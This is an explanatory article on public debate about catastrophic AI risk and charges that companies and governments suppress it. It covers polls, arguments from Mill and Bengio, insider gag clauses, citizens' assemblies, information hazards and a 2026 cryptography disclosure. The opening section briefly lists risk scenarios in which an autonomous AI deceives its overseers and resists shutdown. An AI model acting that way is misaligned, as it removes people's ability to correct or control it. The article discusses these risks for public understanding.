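# Public discussion of AI risk and efforts by powerful actors to suppress it

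## How AI risk became a public question, and what counts as suppression

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. It was long a subject mostly for specialists, but since 2023 it has reached newspapers, legislatures and opinion polls. Much of the evidence is held by a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have a financial stake in what the public concludes, and governments want the technology for economic and military advantage. Some of these powerful actors have responded to public concern with argument. Critics accuse some of them of trying to suppress the discussion, through means ranging from employment contracts to control of the press.

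Experts disagree about the size of the risk, and partly about what it is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths: people using AI to build biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, an autonomous system that deceives its overseers and resists shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, called such worries "complete B.S." in 2024 and asked for the first hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

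AI has advanced a great deal since that remark, so the part of LeCun's case that relied on advanced AI being far off is weaker now. The rest of the dispute is harder to settle because nobody has built a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work), so nobody can count how often one goes wrong. Two people can accept every laboratory result to date and still put the risk at 1% and 50%, because they disagree about whether such a system would have aims that conflict with ours, whether its developers would see small failures first, and whether they would stop if they did.

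### From an open letter to mass attention

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its signatories, including Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major lab stopped, but reporters and pollsters now had a concrete proposal to ask people about.

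Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, which is probably why so many people could sign it. The Future of Life Institute lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. After that it was hard to dismiss the idea as something only outsiders believed. Some people suspected that the companies were advertising the power of their own products, and that suspicion has lasted.

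Some of the signatories later changed their tone. Altman urged senators in 2023 to license AI developers, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In November of that year, OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic. The campaigners asked for more. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the superintelligence statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed it. The second condition makes lifting the ban depend partly on public opinion, so anyone who can control what the public hears would also have some control over whether the ban is lifted.

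By June 2026, AI safety had entered the political mainstream, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, but the risk of extinction was still not quite a mainstream topic. Pope Leo XIV had just published an encyclical on AI that covered unemployment, autonomous weapons and misinformation. The newsletter noted that the encyclical left out extinction, although a Vatican document from January 2025 had raised the existential threat.

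In September 2026, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views on X. According to Axios, millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Within a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but the public heard it as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had given those odds of a crash just before takeoff.

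### What Americans tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

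The September panic probably doesn't account for that 64%. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that the figure was already 63% in February, even though Pew also let people answer "not sure" and 16% did.

Questions about survival give far less stable results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest headline figure, 73%. A Politico poll from the same month, summarised in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), had a slightly lower one. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports only about a quarter for a blunter question. A 2024 YouGov survey, reported by the trade publication MarketingProfs, fell in between.

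| Poll | Fieldwork and sample | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27, 2026; 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Politico, from Landymore | September 2026; over 2,000 adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds "moderate" or higher; 17% "almost certain" |
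| Jain | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| YouGov, from MarketingProfs | November 27–December 3, 2024; 1,110 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race on Earth | 36% very or somewhat concerned |

Most of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes Quinnipiac's question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who puts the chance at 2% can honestly answer "somewhat concerned", and the phrase "could potentially" makes that answer easier to give. Calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair as long as it isn't read as meaning they believe the risk is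 large.

Poll results also depend on the answers offered. Landymore reports that 48% in the Politico poll agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 47% chose slowing down, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

The polls also differ in how they find respondents. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, while YouGov draws on volunteers who sign up to its panel. Roser excludes volunteer panels, citing one in which a fifth of US adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Only 3% did so when Pew put the question to a random sample. Still, leading questions do not explain all of the reported concern about AI. After the pause letter, YouGov reran its own extinction question without first mentioning the letter or its warnings, and allowed "impossible" as an answer.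 The result hardly changed, with 46% concerned and 10% choosing "impossible".

A YouGov survey about technology in general, not just AI, found more concern about nearer harms than about human extinction. Among respondents, 84% were concerned about misinformation, which would include deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development, and 41% about the end of the human race. This may be because people have already encountered false stories and data leaks.

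Concern about job losses depends on whose jobs are at risk, and people seem readier to expect harm to everybody than to themselves. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten people expected AI to cut jobs. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of workers worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. In the 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported, 72% of people were not concerned about their own jobs or hours, so more people were concerned about extinction than about their own work.

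People can also worry about AI without making it a priority. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but still left AI off that list. Jain's title goes too far in saying these voters don't care. A person limited to two issues may pick rent and health care because a vote can plausibly affect them.

The best evidence of change over time comes from a question that YouGov asked in 2023 and repeated later. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The issue was not partisan in 2023 but is starting to become so, which gives politicians a motive to treat warnings as attacks.

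These polls cannot show whether anyone has suppressed the discussion, because they measure public opinion and not whether people who know about the risks are free to speak. The public can be very worried about AI while the few hundred people who know how a particular model behaved in testing keep quiet. The public would have reason to want to hear from those people directly, since 74% of Quinnipiac's September respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

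### Four questions for telling suppression from disagreement

Suppression means using penalties, threats or control over a speaker to stop or deter speech. Counter-speech means answering a claim, whether with argument, ridicule or advertising, while leaving the speaker free to continue. A chilling effect is the silence of people who fear a penalty, even if nobody ever imposes one. It is rarely obvious which of these terms fits a real dispute, so it helps to ask four questions about each one.

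1. Does the act penalise speech or answer it?
2. Does it target claims about danger or technical methods?
3. What shows intent?
4. What shows that anyone fell silent?

Speakers are penalised if they afterwards lose a job, a contract, savings or liberty, but not if they only lose an argument. Criticism from officials is harder to classify because they hold powers that a newspaper columnist lacks. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion, holding that officials may criticise a view as sharply as they like but may not pressure private parties into punishing it for them. The First Amendment binds only government, so a company's actions can be lawful and still fit the definition of suppression.

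Some secrecy is sensible, so it matters whether a restriction covers claims or methods. "This model can help a novice make a pathogen" is a claim about danger. The laboratory steps are a method, and few people want them published. But the proof of the claim may include the method. A fair test for suppression is whether the speaker could have given the warning without the dangerous detail, and whether those who objected would have tolerated that.

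Intent is the hardest to establish, because people rarely write down that they mean to silence somebody. The best evidence is an internal message that says so. Weaker evidence includes timing, breadth (whether the restriction reaches well past its stated purpose) and selectivity (whether others who did the same thing without criticising anyone were left alone). Each can have an innocent explanation. For example, a restriction may be broad because lawyers draft broadly out of habit.

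People who stay silent leave little evidence of it, and the critics who speak publicly are a poor sample of those who might have spoken. A withdrawn paper is better evidence, as is a person who later explains what they held back and why. Even then, whether it shows suppression depends on the reason. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and he added that the company had acted responsibly. His earlier restraint came from loyalty, with no apparent threat of a penalty. American courts are also wary of claims based only on self-restraint. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to army surveillance from people who could show only that they felt deterred. An attempt at suppression still counts as an attempt if it fails, but the amount of silence bears on how much harm it did.

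A rebuttal is clearly not suppression. When LeCun calls fears of extinction "complete B.S.", the people who hold them lose only some readers' good opinion, and they can reply right away. The same is true of President Donald Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026, on their own.

A trade secret clause in an engineer's contract carries a penalty, because the company can sue. If the clause covers only a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) and the methods of training, it protects property and leaves the engineer free to warn the public. If it covers all non-public information about the company, an engineer who tells the public that a model failed a safety test can be sued just as someone who stole the weights can. The broad wording alone does not prove that the company meant to silence warnings, but using the clause against someone who gave one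 would come much closer to proving it.

Lawsuits against critics can likewise be legitimate or suppressive. A company that sues over a false statement of fact is asking a court to decide who is right, and it may deserve to win. But the defendant starts paying lawyers long before any judgment, so a rich plaintiff can punish a poor critic with a hopeless case. American lawyers call this a SLAPP, a strategic lawsuit against public participation, and many states let defendants ask for early dismissal. A reader judging a suit can look first at the merits of the claim, then at whether the plaintiff seeks a correction or seems content with delay and expense.

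An attack advertisement against a legislator who wrote an AI safety law is counter-speech, even if it is unfair and has an enormous budget. The legislator can still speak, and voters decide. Other legislators may see the attack and drop their own bills to avoid the same treatment. That would be a chilling effect but not suppression in the strict sense, unless the funders had made a threat by letting it be known that they would do the same to anyone who proposed a similar law.

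An official can deter someone by threatening prosecution without filing a charge, because the prospect of prison is enough. Whether the threat counts as suppression depends on the conduct it targets. A prosecutor who warns a researcher against giving stolen model weights to a foreign government is enforcing the law. Threatening a researcher because they frightened people is suppression, even if the researcher ignores the threat.

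## The case for open debate

Threatening a researcher into silence also harms other people. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion harms the people who reject it even more than those who hold it, because they lose the chance to discover that they are wrong. Two other arguments for debating AI risk openly are that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, and that the companies with the best evidence profit from continuing to develop AI.

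### Correcting errors

Mill wrote mostly about religion and morals, but his argument carries over to AI if one adds the third premise below:

1. Whoever decides what the public may hear about AI risk could be wrong about that risk.
2. People correct their mistakes through experience and discussion.
3. Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so discussion has to do more of the work.
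4. Silencing one side removes the objections most likely to expose a mistake.

If Mill's arguments for open debate are right, silencing either side makes a fatal mistake more likely to go uncorrected. They are reasons to protect LeCun's scepticism as much as Hinton's warnings. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side, but experts on AI risk are nowhere near agreement.

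An official might want to suppress a warning, true or not, because it could cause a panic. Mill argued that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion and needs as much discussion as the opinion does. The official still has to know how likely the warning is to be true, since some panic may be acceptable if the danger is real.

The third premise is also a problem for the argument. Discussion works best when experience eventually shows who was right, as when a clinical trial shows whether a drug works. Without such a test, two camps can argue for decades without either having to concede. Today's models provide partial evidence, such as how they behave in safety tests, but companies hold much of it, so a debate is much less useful if their staff can't take part.

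Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, makes a similar argument in statistical terms. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he likens dictators to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which settles on one interpretation of the data. Democratic decision-making, he writes, is closer to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs all the plausible interpretations. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new system is harmless and a 40% chance that it is disastrous. Someone who considers only the likelier possibility will switch it on, while someone who weighs both will not. Real democracies fit the comparison less well, because a legislature that passes a bill by 51 votes to 49 also acts on one view. Their resemblance to Bayesian reasoning lies in the discussion before the vote.

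Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has long argued that groups decide better when their members think differently. Her book *Democratic Reason* (2013) draws on a formula from the social scientist Scott Page, which states that the squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Say a model has 30 serious flaws, and one tester guesses 10 while another guesses 40. Their squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250, and the variance of their guesses is 225. Their average guess, 25, is off by only 5, and 5 squared equals 250 minus 225. If both testers had guessed 10, their average would have been no more accurate than either guess.

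People who work at the same AI company have a lot in common, so they may well make the same mistakes. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) argues for consulting widely partly because a broader range of minds catches errors that a narrower one misses. Page's arithmetic supports this only when the newcomers know something relevant, because wild guesses increase the average error as well as the variance.

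### Consent

Even if ordinary people had nothing to add to the experts' judgement, they might still be owed a say. Bengio told an audience in Berlin in November 2026 that "we are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment" run by about a dozen people, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). Spelled out, the complaint is roughly this:

1. Frontier developers expose billions of people to a serious risk that those people did not choose.
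2. Nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their agreement, or at least a fair collective decision in which they have a say.
3. A say is worth little to people who cannot hear what the risk is and what critics and defenders make of it.

Therefore the people at risk are entitled to an open debate. A developer who thinks the risk is negligible will reject the first premise, and may be right. But people disagree about whether the risk is serious, and the developer's confidence can't settle that question for everyone else.

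The second premise allows for a collective decision because requiring unanimous consent would give each of eight billion people a veto. Governments make companies demonstrate the safety of aircraft, buildings and medicines to independent evaluators. Bengio complained in Berlin that AI companies still do much of the evaluation of their own systems. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes democracy as a way to make the use of power legitimate through open deliberation and collective self-government. No single country's democracy can do that for a risk that crosses borders, since an American vote would not express the consent of Brazilians. This is one reason to treat the risks as global, as *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) argues we must.

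The public has not consented to the risks of AI by using AI products, though some people argue that it has. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to whatever its developer trains next, and people who have never used a chatbot bear the same risk.

The public currently has only a small formal role. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) points out that when Altman and the AI critic Gary Marcus testified to Congress in 2023, both asked for a new regulatory agency and neither mentioned the public. In 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the statement "We Must Act Now". According to Landemore, it called on economists, policymakers and technology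 leaders to act, and mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

The consent argument supports letting people be heard, but it doesn't favor any particular decision. A patient whose disease AI might help cure stands to lose if development slows, and has as good a claim to be heard as someone who fears extinction.

### Conflict of interest

Frontier developers have a stake in whether their models are judged safe. People with a stake in a question tend to read the evidence in their own favour, often in good faith, and a company can also choose which evidence to release. So the public should not rely on a company's word that its models are safe, and needs outside checks and staff who are free to contradict their employer.

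Mill thought it obvious that a government "not identified in interest with the people" should not prescribe their opinions. A company cannot prescribe the public's opinions, but it has some power over what its staff disclose.

A conflict of interest does not have to involve money. In an open letter to researchers, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), Bengio, a university professor, admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe about the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved. This makes it more plausible that company researchers deceive themselves, but it also means that leaving industry does not solve the problem. People who have built careers on warning about AI may deceive themselves in the opposite direction, by overestimating the risks.

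A conflict of interest does not always keep people quiet. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors, filed in October 2026, acknowledged that advanced AI could pose existential risks and that the company's safety measures might not be enough. Companies have a legal reason to be frank in a prospectus, because investors can sue if it omits a material risk. They face no comparable pressure to tell the public which model failed which test.

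Outside evaluators could fill some of that gap. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Landemore and Tang object in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the labs would engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

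### What ten insiders can tell the public

A hypothetical example shows how much information is lost when insiders can't speak. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and ten insiders work on it. Each independently has a 30% chance of seeing warning signs if the problem exists and a 5% chance if it does not. Everyone who sees warning signs says so.

The public can use Bayes' theorem to update the odds that the problem exists. Each observation multiplies the odds by its probability if the problem exists divided by its probability if it doesn't. The starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each warning multiplies them by 0.30/0.05, or 6, and each silent insider multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.737.

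- If all ten are silent, the odds are 0.25 × 0.737¹⁰, or about 0.012. The chance of a problem falls to about 1%.
- If three warn and seven are silent, the odds are 0.25 × 6³ × 0.737⁷, or about 6.4. The chance rises to about 86%.

A single warning lowers the chance that the problem is real to about 9%, because nine colleagues saw nothing. Three or more insiders will speak up 62% of the time if the problem is real and 1% of the time if it is not.

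Now suppose the company gags all ten. They stay silent whatever they saw, so their silence is not evidence either way and the chance stays at 20%. This also hurts a company with a safe model, because its staff's silence can no longer reassure anyone. If the gag is secret, the public will wrongly take the silence as good news and put the chance at 1%.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

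| Assumption | Chance of a problem if all ten are silent | Chance of a problem after warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Free, independent and accurate insiders | 1% | 86% after three |
| A gag on all ten | 20% | None possible |
| Fear: only one in five who see signs will speak | 13% | 97% after three |
| Shared information: all ten rely on the same test | 16% | 60% after all ten |
| Exaggeration: one in ten who see nothing will warn anyway | 1% | 33% after three |

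When insiders share all their information, ten warnings are only as much evidence as one. If they share some of it, which is more realistic for colleagues, ten warnings are stronger evidence than one but weaker than ten independent warnings. Exaggeration makes each warning weaker evidence, and it would take five of them to bring the chance of danger back to about 85%. Silence stays just as reassuring, because even the insiders inclined to exaggerate have given no warning. But the public needs to know about the exaggeration, or it will put the chance of danger at 86% when it should be 33%.

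When people are afraid to speak up, silence is much less reassuring, and three warnings are stronger evidence of danger than they would otherwise be, because other people have probably seen the same signs and kept quiet.

### Objections

One worry about open debate is that attention goes to whoever makes the most alarming claim. In September 2026, Dignum wrote in *Thinking in Public*, a blog on AI governance, that journalists from at least five countries had asked her within days about AI "taking control" and the odds of armageddon. She thinks AI will not kill everyone, and worries more about companies that control it without accountability. The bias toward alarming claims is real, but penalizing insiders who speak out would probably make it worse, because it deters careful people with jobs to lose and leaves the subject to people who have little to lose and may know less. This argument does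 not cover insiders who exaggerate. Other experts need enough detail to check the evidence behind those insiders' claims.

Debate can also polarise people, and the growing gap between American liberals and conservatives on AI extinction suggests that it may be doing so here. But when James Fishkin of Stanford and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together in 2019 for a long weekend of moderated discussion, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals. Most people encounter the AI debate on social media, without the balanced briefing papers those voters received. The risk of polarisation is a good reason to improve the conditions for debate, but a weak reason for secrecy, since parties can polarise over rumours too.

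Publishing some true information is plainly dangerous. Even Bengio wants researchers to keep methods of defence against rogue AI confidential, because attackers could use them. But if experts debated in private whether there is a danger, and how large it is, they would still need to be free to disagree with their employers. OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff in autumn 2026, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote afterwards, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right about the fear, it would damage discussion inside the company as well as outside it.

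Private talks also cannot create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Landemore and Tang explain why it matters with a stag hunt, a situation from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who isn't sure the others will stay will go after a hare. An AI company might likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but still race because it can't tell what its rivals will do. A secret report to that company won't reassure it about its rivals.

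Perhaps the most common objection to open debate is that the public lacks expertise. Most people can't judge whether a training method would make a model deceptive, and it would be silly to put that to a vote. But computer scientists have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable in return for what benefit, which is a separate question from how likely a disaster is. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) considers which questions suit ordinary citizens. Its suggestions include setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Open debate also helps experts, since many work outside the company that made a finding and learn about it only if somebody publishes it.

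### Putting AI questions to ordinary citizens

Organisers have tested how well ordinary people handle such questions. In a deliberative poll, they survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, hold small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then survey them again. A control group that does not deliberate helps separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and ends with written recommendations. According to Landemore and colleagues, the OECD documented nearly 600 deliberations among randomly selected people over about 20 years. Irish assemblies, for example, led to successful referendums on marriage equality and abortion.

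*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on an October 2025 deliberation in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about work, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. The following month, the lab gathered 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. During the discussion, they became open to those uses too, with safeguards such as requiring the user's approval before a final step.

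That response does not amount to panic. An earlier experiment by Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues, which also used a control group, even found that participants became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning more about its specific uses, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*.

Assemblies have produced similarly moderate advice. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, started from 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a survey of 734 residents and an assembly of 40, whose 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The assembly was small, and people who agree to discuss AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours. In Snohomish County, Washington state, a randomly selected assembly presented its report to the county council in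 July 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* summarises the assembly's view as cautious, with AI supporting administration but not replacing democratic accountability.

AI companies have run the largest exercises. Landemore reports that Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality drew nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, and that its two later forums on generative AI had more than 1,000 participants each. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a model should follow. Anthropic trained a model on those principles, and it was less biased in some areas than the company's standard model.

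The same conflict of interest arises here. DemNext objects in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* that the labs set the agenda in such exercises, the results are not binding, and organisers have filtered out people who know little about AI. Landemore would still start with a global consultation run through the companies' own chatbots, because nothing else reaches hundreds of millions of people quickly. She concedes that the models reflect unrepresentative values and that a few labs would control them, so she wants human assemblies to correct or replace the consultation's first draft.

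Most of these deliberations dealt with everyday uses of AI. People who can sensibly weigh privacy against convenience may or may not do as well when weighing a 10% chance of extinction against cures for disease. Landemore and Tang want to find out by holding a citizens' assembly, independent of the labs and of any national government, on the pace of frontier AI.

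## Reasons to hold back information or alarm

A citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI would need to know that a model can find flaws in the software that banks use, but it would not need a list of them. Most people who favour some secrecy about AI want to withhold only that sort of detail, such as attack code, laboratory recipes and model weights. Others instead want everyone to talk less about AI being dangerous, because they think the talk itself does harm.

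Withholding information and discouraging alarm need separate defences, though they are easy to confuse because supporters call both "responsible". A researcher who withholds a method can still warn everyone of the danger, whereas discouraging alarm may keep the public from hearing about the danger at all, even when it is real.

### Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Correction, the usual remedy for harmful speech, doesn't work here because the information is true.

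Bostrom divided these hazards into many types, which *Types of information hazards* briefly defines. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing people's attention to public information they had overlooked. The weights of a model that can design pathogens would be a data hazard. News that such a model exists could be an idea hazard, because a rival would learn that building one is possible.

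A warning can be hazardous even if it contains no method, because it can reveal that something dangerous is possible. The hazard depends on how much of the difficulty lay in knowing that. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, but the Soviet Union still needed four years and effective espionage to build one.

A second problem arises when several people hold the same dangerous information. Suppose ten people have a result that would do more harm than good if published. Each has a 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing anyway, independently of the others. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one publishes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can happen even when everyone means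 well, because the person most likely to publish is the one who most underestimates the harm.

Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people in this position defer to the group's judgement instead of acting alone. In the example, requiring two of the ten to favour publishing would reduce the chance of a mistake to about 9%, and requiring six would reduce it to about three in a million. These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. A vote would help much less if all ten had read the same misleading article.

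The same arithmetic is a reason against secrecy when any one reviewer can veto publication. If a safety report would do more good than harm, but ten managers must all approve it and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is about a 40% chance that the report is never published.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle because a good deal of progress came from people who acted against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. It also cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that past experience does not clearly support the principle. The objection is stronger for warnings than for dangerous technical information, such as a pathogen's sequence, which cannot be taken back once it is released. If an insider wrongly warns that a model is dangerous, colleagues can answer, and the company suffers some embarrassment and perhaps a brief fall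 in its share price.

### Fission and bird flu

Soon after chemists in Germany split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to cause more splits, the chain reaction could power a bomb. In February 1939 he asked the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish research on chain reactions, and he urged Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to hold back too. Joliot-Curie's team published its neutron measurements in *Nature* that March and April anyway. By late April, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about the uses of fission.

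Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor, and American physicists formed a committee that kept sensitive papers out of the journals. In Germany, Walther Bothe wrongly concluded from his own measurements that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since some German scientists suspected that Bothe's graphite was impure. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

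Szilard never wanted silence about the danger itself, and in August 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. But the warning was private, and American voters learned of the bomb only after the government had used it.

The dispute over bird flu took place largely in public. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. By 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each engineered versions of it that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. That December, a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause lasted a year.

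Both papers had been published in full by the end of June. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February preferred full publication after a delay, partly because countries monitoring wild strains needed to know which mutations to look for, and nobody had a workable way to give the details only to them. In March the board approved revised versions of the papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board never asked anyone to stop talking about the danger. No one is known to have misused the papers, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was wise, because taking a small risk of a pandemic could be a mistake even if no pandemic follows.

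### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2026. They announced in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptography on which the internet relies. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself and are as old as the algorithms, patching one program would not remove them.

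Anthropic and OpenAI first told the US government about the encryption flaws their models had found, and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had already announced on December 2 that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use.

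The two companies told the public that there is a problem and what to do about it. NIST, the federal standards agency, has approved post-quantum standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. These rely on different mathematics and don't share the affected algorithms' weaknesses, so the companies urged everyone to adopt them sooner. Both companies moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

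A warning could leave out the dangerous details because defenders and attackers need different information. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how the old kind fails, which a thief would need to know. Withholding details works less well when defenders need them too, as the countries monitoring flu did, or when no defence exists yet.

The companies do publish some of these findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did little to help criminals.

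Even well-judged secrecy makes the public rely on the people who keep the secret. On December 2 the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while the three agencies together found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief. Both could be true if an attack is serious but still hard to carry out. Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. But outsiders can't check this, and bitcoin owners can't tell whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures is affected.

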